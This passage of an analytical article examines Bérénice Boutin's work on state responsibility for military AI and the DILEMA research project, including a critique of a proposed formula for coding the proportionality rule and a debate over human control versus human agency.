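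Outsiders can rarely check whether a state has done its review properly. This may be why the AIV and CAVV wanted states to put the review duty into national law and suggested requiring them to publish the results. Boutin later returned to the subject in a November 2023 talk on states' duties in the design, development and adoption of military AI, which the Asser Institute lists in its *Presentations*.

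### When another state pulls the trigger

The third part concerns derived responsibility, which she had already studied in her articles on military partners. Suppose one state uses AI to generate a list of possible targets and gives it to an ally, on the understanding that the ally will verify each one. The ally attacks without adequate human approval and hits people it had no right to attack. The strikes are the ally's acts, but the first state can be responsible for its own part if it learns what is happening, for instance because the mistakes recur, and continues to send targets.

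Boutin applied a standard of actual knowledge to Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which covers help to another state. The duty to ensure respect for humanitarian law has a lower standard, that the state should have known. The Guiding Principles, which she had helped to draft, would apply this lower standard to assistance generally.

The lower standard would make a difference with AI because a problem may show only as an error rate over many strikes, and the ally may not share the results with the supplier. Under a test of actual knowledge, the supplier then benefits from not asking for them. But if it never tested its software properly, it may already have breached its own duty at the design stage, whatever it later learned about the strikes.

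Boutin also argued that a state that is not fighting can be responsible if it knowingly transfers surveillance or targeting software to a government that uses it to violate international law. In her view, the Arms Trade Treaty, which covers parts and components, also restricts exports of AI for use in weapons. She argued that a state must take reasonable steps to regulate companies within its jurisdiction, and that their international structure does not excuse inaction.

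### The responsibility gap

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" that arises when a machine learns to behave in ways that nobody can predict or control well enough to be fairly blamed. The problem is most serious in criminal law, which usually requires intent. Boutin wrote that there is no such gap "as far as state responsibility is concerned", because someone always made a choice that led to the system's use.

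Boutin has considerable support on attribution. She cites Robin Geiß and Rebecca Crootof, among others, as finding the matter straightforward. Pacholska argued that AI raises no unique problem for state responsibility, since a commander must authorise every weapon's deployment in accordance with humanitarian law. For the systems armies use today, these scholars disagree with Boutin far more about the reasoning than about the result.

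State responsibility requires a breach as well as attribution. If a well-tested system mistakes a bus for a troop carrier and a commander with good reason to trust it orders a strike, the strike is clearly an act of the state. It is much less clear that the state has broken the principle of distinction, which forbids attacks directed at civilians, if everyone involved honestly believed that the passengers were soldiers. In Pacholska's view, this is the real gap, and it predates AI because humanitarian law had never settled the effect of such mistakes. She also noted that a simple mechanical malfunction usually counts as *force majeure*, an event beyond the state's control that excuses the state.

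Compliance-by-design closes part of this gap, because a state that skipped its tests has breached a separate duty. But it does not help the families of the bus passengers if the state tested carefully and the system failed anyway. Boutin asked whether negligence was a sufficient standard for such unpredictable technology. Strict liability would cover the case, but she acknowledged that states would have to adopt new rules to introduce it. Her claim is therefore right about attribution, but too broad if it means that victims can always hold some state responsible.

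Other critics focus on what happens after a breach. Francine Zigane, in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, deals first with the conditions for responsibility and then, separately, with how to implement it. In 2017, Daniele Amoroso doubted that state responsibility could satisfactorily secure accountability for autonomous weapons, and favoured individual responsibility. Boutin replied that the two forms of responsibility operate side by side. She added that a responsible state must also stop the violation and, where appropriate, guarantee that it will not happen again.

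Her reply states the law correctly, but it does not give victims a court. The Mothers of Srebrenica had a national court willing to hear them and a detailed record of who decided what, yet they waited until 2019 for a final ruling. Victims of a classified targeting system would also need its logs and test results, which the state holds.

The most recent argument that a gap exists comes from León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, another Asser researcher, in an opinion article that the Asser Institute summarises in *AI Is killing autonomously* (2026). He described a swarm of ten autonomous drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut in Ukraine, and a Russian drone with an Nvidia chip that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. He argues that the law depends too heavily on a human soldier making a deliberate choice. He wants a treaty with enforceable duties for states that deploy unpredictable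 weapons and liability for the companies that develop them.

Neither attack is a counterexample to Boutin's account of attribution. The maker of the Bakhmut drones said, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area. Someone selected that area and launched the swarm, so the attack fits her second scenario. Combatants are also generally lawful targets, so their deaths alone do not show a breach. If Russian forces launched the Zaporizhzhia drone, attributing the attack to Russia is easy, but proving that it was unlawful and obtaining compensation are harder. Castellanos-Jankiewicz's argument about enforcement is stronger, especially where a weapon operates unobserved and leaves little evidence of why it attacked.

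He and Boutin differ most over the remedy. In 2021 she wanted states to implement existing law before they sought a new treaty. When a CCW review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, governments had to decide whether to begin negotiating binding rules. According to Willemsen's *Human Responsibility and Accountability* (2026), an analysis from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, the UN expert group's 2026 report for the CCW places few direct obligations on manufacturers. By Boutin's reasoning, states already have to regulate these companies. But they only have to take reasonable care, and each government decides in the first instance what is reasonable for its own arms industry.

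## The DILEMA project: law, philosophy and computer modelling

Boutin's argument left other disciplines to work out how engineers could build legal duties into military AI. By the time she published it, she was leading a project that employed a philosopher and a computer scientist. In November 2019 NWO had granted €615,000 for "Agency and Compliance by Design in Military AI Technologies", which became DILEMA. The grant was one of five in this round of NWO's responsible innovation programme, according to the Asser Institute, and Boutin ran the project on behalf of the University of Amsterdam.

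The project ran from September 2020 to December 2024. When it began, Boutin still belonged to the institute's strand on human dignity and human security. The project's partners included organisations that build military AI, buy it and campaign against some of its uses. The first partners were TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied research; the defence company Thales Nederland; The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS); the peace organisation PAX; and the Graduate Institute in Geneva. NATO's Office of Legal Affairs, the Dutch defence ministry and an international society of military lawyers had joined by the time work began.

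The researchers wanted military AI to support soldiers' judgement without replacing it. The Asser Institute announced three research questions: why people must stay involved in certain military functions, where their role matters most, and how to secure that role by technical means. In *Killer algorithms* (2021), an interview with the University of Amsterdam, Boutin said the project looked at military AI "in its broadest sense", which included much more than autonomous weapons.

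The team also promised practical results. The Asser Institute's *Societal Relevance and Impact* lists policy guidelines on human control, technical standards and test protocols, and model rules of engagement (orders on when soldiers may use force). It also includes plans for a laboratory in The Hague to test whether AI systems comply with international law.

### Who did what

Boutin led the project and wrote about law. The Asser Institute's *Publications*, DILEMA's list for 2020 to 2024, includes her article on state responsibility for military AI, an article on military partners, and a chapter on human control that she wrote with Taylor Woodcock. Her only publication there with the philosopher or the computer scientist is a joint policy statement from 2023, and most of the collaboration across disciplines was among her colleagues.

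Sadjad Soltanzadeh, the philosopher, studied what it means to be an agent. In talks in 2022, some with Klaudia Klonowska, he proposed redefining agents as "impactful entities", and in 2024 he published a metaphysical account of agency for people who govern technology. His definition fits uneasily with Boutin's legal work. She had resisted treating software as an agent, but if having an impact is enough to be one, a targeting program could qualify.

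Woodcock and Klonowska, then PhD researchers in law, worked on decision-support systems. Woodcock examined how this software affects commanders' judgement of civilian harm. Her thesis, *Human-machine (learning) interactions* (2026), covers war and law in the AI era. Klonowska first studied whether states must review decision-support software under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I.

For her thesis, *Techno-legal tinkering in war* (2026), Klonowska interviewed military practitioners. She found that armed forces keep modifying and retraining their AI models, and that this shapes legal norms as well as the software. Examples include the attempt to encode what counts as "reasonable" conduct and the confidence score, a number meant to increase users' trust in the output. She argues that the promise of gradual improvement hides faults inherent in the systems, so that users come to accept the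 uncertainty as normal.

Tomasz Zurek, the computer scientist, and Tom van Engers, a professor of legal knowledge management and a project supervisor, tried to express rules of war in a form a computer can apply. They wrote a working paper on proportionality with Woodcock and Magdalena Pacholska, and built a more complete model with Jonathan Kwik, a lawyer at the University of Amsterdam. Boutin is not an author of either work.

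### A rule of war as a formula

Kwik, Zurek and van Engers (2022), in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, set out to show that software could in theory apply the legal tests that a commander applies before an attack. The most difficult is proportionality, the rule against excessive civilian harm that Boutin doubted programmers could code. The proposed system would work in four steps:

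1. A commander sets the goals of the operation as minimum levels of military advantage.
2. The software lists the available attacks, each with its own target, weapon and timing, and predicts their possible results and how likely each result is.
3. The software scores the results. People first give numbers to a set of sample results, according to how far each one serves values such as military advantage or civilian life. A machine-learning model learns from these labels to score new results. The scores and probabilities together give each attack an expected military advantage (MA) and an expected incidental harm to civilians (IH).
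4. The software divides harm by advantage. The attack passes the proportionality test if IH/MA ≤ p, where p is the highest acceptable ratio.

A system of this kind would also filter out attacks that do not meet the commander's goals or that break a weapons treaty. If two targets offered a similar advantage, it would choose the one that endangered fewer civilians. Another test, for the duty to minimise civilian harm, selects the attack with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage.

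Suppose a commander has three ways to attack an ammunition depot and needs an advantage of at least 4. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Attack | Military advantage | Civilian harm | Harm ÷ advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small bomb at night | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Large bomb at night | 10 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Large bomb by day | 10 | 8 | 0.80 |

If p is 0.5, the daytime attack is illegal and the other two are proportionate. If p is 0.9, all three are proportionate. Most of the legal judgement is therefore in choosing p, and humanitarian law gives no number for "excessive". Kwik and colleagues do not explain who would set p or how. A human commander decides what is excessive in each case, but somebody would have to give this system a figure in advance.

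The test for minimising harm has a different problem. It selects the large bomb at night because that option has the lowest ratio, 0.20, although the small bomb would achieve the commander's goal with half the civilian harm. The authors reason that commanders need not accept a precaution that sacrifices too much military advantage. That is a fair reading of the law, but the small bomb is enough here, and a military lawyer could well object to using the large one.

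The filters can also conflict. Each one examines the full list of attacks separately, and an attack must pass them all. If a treaty banned the large bomb, the treaty filter would reject it, but the harm filter would still reject the small bomb because its ratio is higher than the large bomb's. The system would then find no lawful attack even though one existed. Programmers could probably fix this by applying the treaty filter first. Translating law into formulas is still useful, because a vague sentence in a legal article would have hidden the mistake.

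Kwik and colleagues present the split between scoring and legal tests as a strength. Neural networks, whose reasoning is hard to inspect, may do the predicting and scoring, while explicit rules do the legal reasoning. An investigator could then see which test an attack passed. But the numbers in that test come from the neural networks, so a record might show that a strike passed at 0.20 without showing why the software predicted so little harm.

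People would set the model's goals, the sample scores and presumably the value of p. In the fully autonomous version, they would make all these judgements before the software chose an attack. A decision-support system could use only some of the tests and leave the choice to an officer. The researchers had not built the system when they wrote the paper, and they conceded that some functions, such as telling combatants from civilians, might remain very difficult. They published another paper on the model in 2023.

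Klonowska's findings are a reason for caution about the whole approach. She treated attempts to code legal reasonableness as part of the problem, while Zurek and his co-authors tried to show that the law could be coded. The two positions are compatible if the formulas serve only to expose hidden choices, but they conflict if an army treats a passing score as proof that an attack is lawful.

### Human control or human agency?

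DILEMA's researchers gradually came to prefer the concept of human agency to the standard of meaningful human control. By agency they mean people's capacity to deliberate, perceive, set goals and decide when working with AI. "Agency" was already in the title of the 2019 grant, but Boutin spoke on meaningful human control at a NATO workshop in October 2021, and her 2022 chapter with Woodcock, "Aspects of Realizing (Meaningful) Human Control: A Legal Perspective", still used the older standard.

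The team explained its preference in the Asser Institute's *DILEMA Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military*, dated January 2023. Boutin, Klonowska, Pacholska, Soltanzadeh, Woodcock and Zurek wrote that the control standard had helped frame the first debates on autonomous weapons but could not deal with the ways people and AI systems influence each other.

Decision-support software illustrates what they meant. An officer may have full authority and enough time to reject a target, but if software has selected the images and reports the officer sees, it has influenced the decision before the officer begins to exercise control. Asking about agency includes asking what the officer could perceive and who set the system's goals. It also includes asking about designers and regulators, who exercise their agency before anyone deploys the system.

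Supporters of meaningful human control can answer that this objection applies only to a narrow version of their standard. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who co-wrote the 2018 position paper with Boutin, proposed a broader version with two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. It must also be possible to trace the outcome to at least one person who understands both the system and their own moral responsibility for it. An officer who approves targets without understanding them would not meet the second condition, no matter which controls the officer could operate.

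They can also argue that control is easier to write into a treaty. PAX belongs to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty to require meaningful human control over the use of force. Negotiators can turn control into specific duties, such as limiting where a weapon may operate or ensuring that someone can stop it. It is harder to say when a state has left its soldiers too little agency, and the Statement sets no minimum.

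Agency therefore seems the better concept for studying how decision-support software affects people, although control seems better suited to writing a rule that a state can break. Boutin was still using the older term, control, in March 2023, two months after the date of the Statement, when she spoke in Vienna on "Human Control over Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence". Later that month, Soltanzadeh gave a lecture at Asser subtitled "Moving Beyond 'Human Control'".

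### What the Statement recommends

The ten-point Statement calls on governments to extend their negotiations beyond autonomous weapons to other military AI, especially decision support for intelligence, surveillance and finding targets, and to consider what happens when several AI systems interact. It also says that companies should involve soldiers, legal advisers and ethicists in design, and that states should train their forces to recognise risks such as automation bias.

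The fifth point clearly reflects Boutin's legal argument. It holds states responsible for ensuring that they and the companies under their jurisdiction design AI in line with international law. Another point calls for any AI used in targeting to be legally reviewed and certified, then monitored while in use.

The authors were more specific about attacks on people, warning that using data-driven algorithms to identify human targets creates serious risks of unlawful attacks. They wanted humans to define precise criteria for such targets. They also wrote that armed forces should not delegate decisions that "necessarily require human engagement and judgement". They did not list those decisions, although the project had set out to identify where human involvement matters most, so a defence ministry could agree with the statement without changing anything it does.

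The DILEMA researchers concentrated on what states and companies could do under existing law, an approach Boutin also recommended to the Dutch government. Unlike the two Dutch advisory bodies in 2021, they did not ask for a treaty or a ban on any kind of weapon.

### The 2023 conference and the 2026 book

The project held its main conference at the Asser Institute on 12 and 13 October 2023. The institute's *DILEMA 2023 Conference* (2023) lists topics ranging from deterrence to emotions in military decisions. Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan, of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, discussed large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. One of her examples was Hermes, an experimental model that students at a US Marine Corps school had used in a planning exercise. Citing Klonowska's work, she argued that such models probably count as decision-support systems and may need a weapons review,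 depending on how closely their output affects targeting.

Six of the conference talks correspond to chapters in *Legal, Ethical, and Technical Dilemmas in Military Artificial Intelligence*, an open-access book that Boutin edited with Woodcock and Soltanzadeh. Asser's press published it in April 2026. The book's thirteen chapters cover theory, law and ethics, technical methods, and governance.

Boutin's account of state responsibility leaves a gap when a carefully tested system fails anyway. One of the technical chapters, *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (2026), addresses this gap by proposing that armed forces report and analyse each failure and use the results to decide how to deploy the system next. This doesn't help the victims of the first accident, which may be unavoidable, but a second would be much harder to excuse because an army that has studied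 the first can no longer call the same failure unforeseeable.

Klonowska's thesis points to a risk in this proposal too. An army could present each correction as progress and keep using a system it should withdraw. Repeated assessment of a system protects civilians only if someone has the power to withdraw it.

According to the Asser Institute's *Rhetoric and regulation* (2025), Klonowska and Woodcock use another chapter to question the common practice of asking whether humans or machines perform better in war. The Statement had already recommended judging humans and machines together, by their combined effects on military decisions and on compliance with the law. An algorithm that recognises vehicles more accurately than a soldier may lead to worse attacks if the soldier stops checking its output.

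### Influence on policy and design

The project reached policymakers. The Asser Institute lists talks by Boutin to NATO in 2020 and 2021 and to an informal EU meeting on the military use of new technologies in February 2021. Her colleagues were more visible at the international summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Klonowska spoke on decision support at the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, a week after the institute published the Statement.

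At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, DILEMA organised a session on whether military personnel can understand and use the explanations that AI systems provide. Woodcock was one of the speakers and Marta Bo moderated, according to the Asser Institute's *Breakout Session at REAIM 2024* (2024). Boutin was not on the panel. The Carnegie Council (2024) reported that about 30 governments at the summit did not endorse its statements, so even an idea that reached the final text would not have had general support.

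The best evidence of influence is still the Dutch advice of December 2021, whose passage on strict liability closely resembles Boutin's briefing paper. But that paper was legal analysis, so its apparent effect is not evidence for or against the value of DILEMA's philosophy or computer models.

The Dutch foreign ministry launched a global commission, GC REAIM, at the 2023 summit, with DILEMA's partner HCSS as its secretariat. The commission's report, *Responsible by Design* (2025), recommended building legal and ethical compliance into AI from the earliest stages of development. This is close to Boutin's compliance-by-design, but may not have come from DILEMA. No DILEMA researcher was among the commissioners or listed experts, and the commission could easily have taken the idea from van den Hoven, who helped to draft the report and had long argued for designing values into technology.

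The spread of the word "agency" is equally hard to trace. Ingvild Bode, a professor of international relations in Denmark, used it in the title of her policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*. She had given a DILEMA lecture and spoken at the 2023 conference, so she may have influenced the project or been influenced by it.

There is less evidence of an effect on the design of AI systems. Iris Cohen and Gregor Pavlin, two engineers at the defence company Thales, presented methods for verifying and certifying AI at the 2023 conference, and a related chapter appears in the book. Their participation shows that the company was interested, but not that it changed a product as a result. Armed forces may be developing systems like the one Kwik and colleagues described, but they would probably keep them secret, so outsiders could miss a real effect.

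The team's promised practical results are easier to check. Its publication list to 2024 contains no test protocols or model rules of engagement, and the project's news pages do not report that a testing laboratory opened. In November 2024, less than two months before the project ended, the researchers organised a workshop on rules of engagement with the ELSA Lab Defence. Boutin had said that the lab would build on DILEMA's work, and Kwik had already joined it as a researcher.
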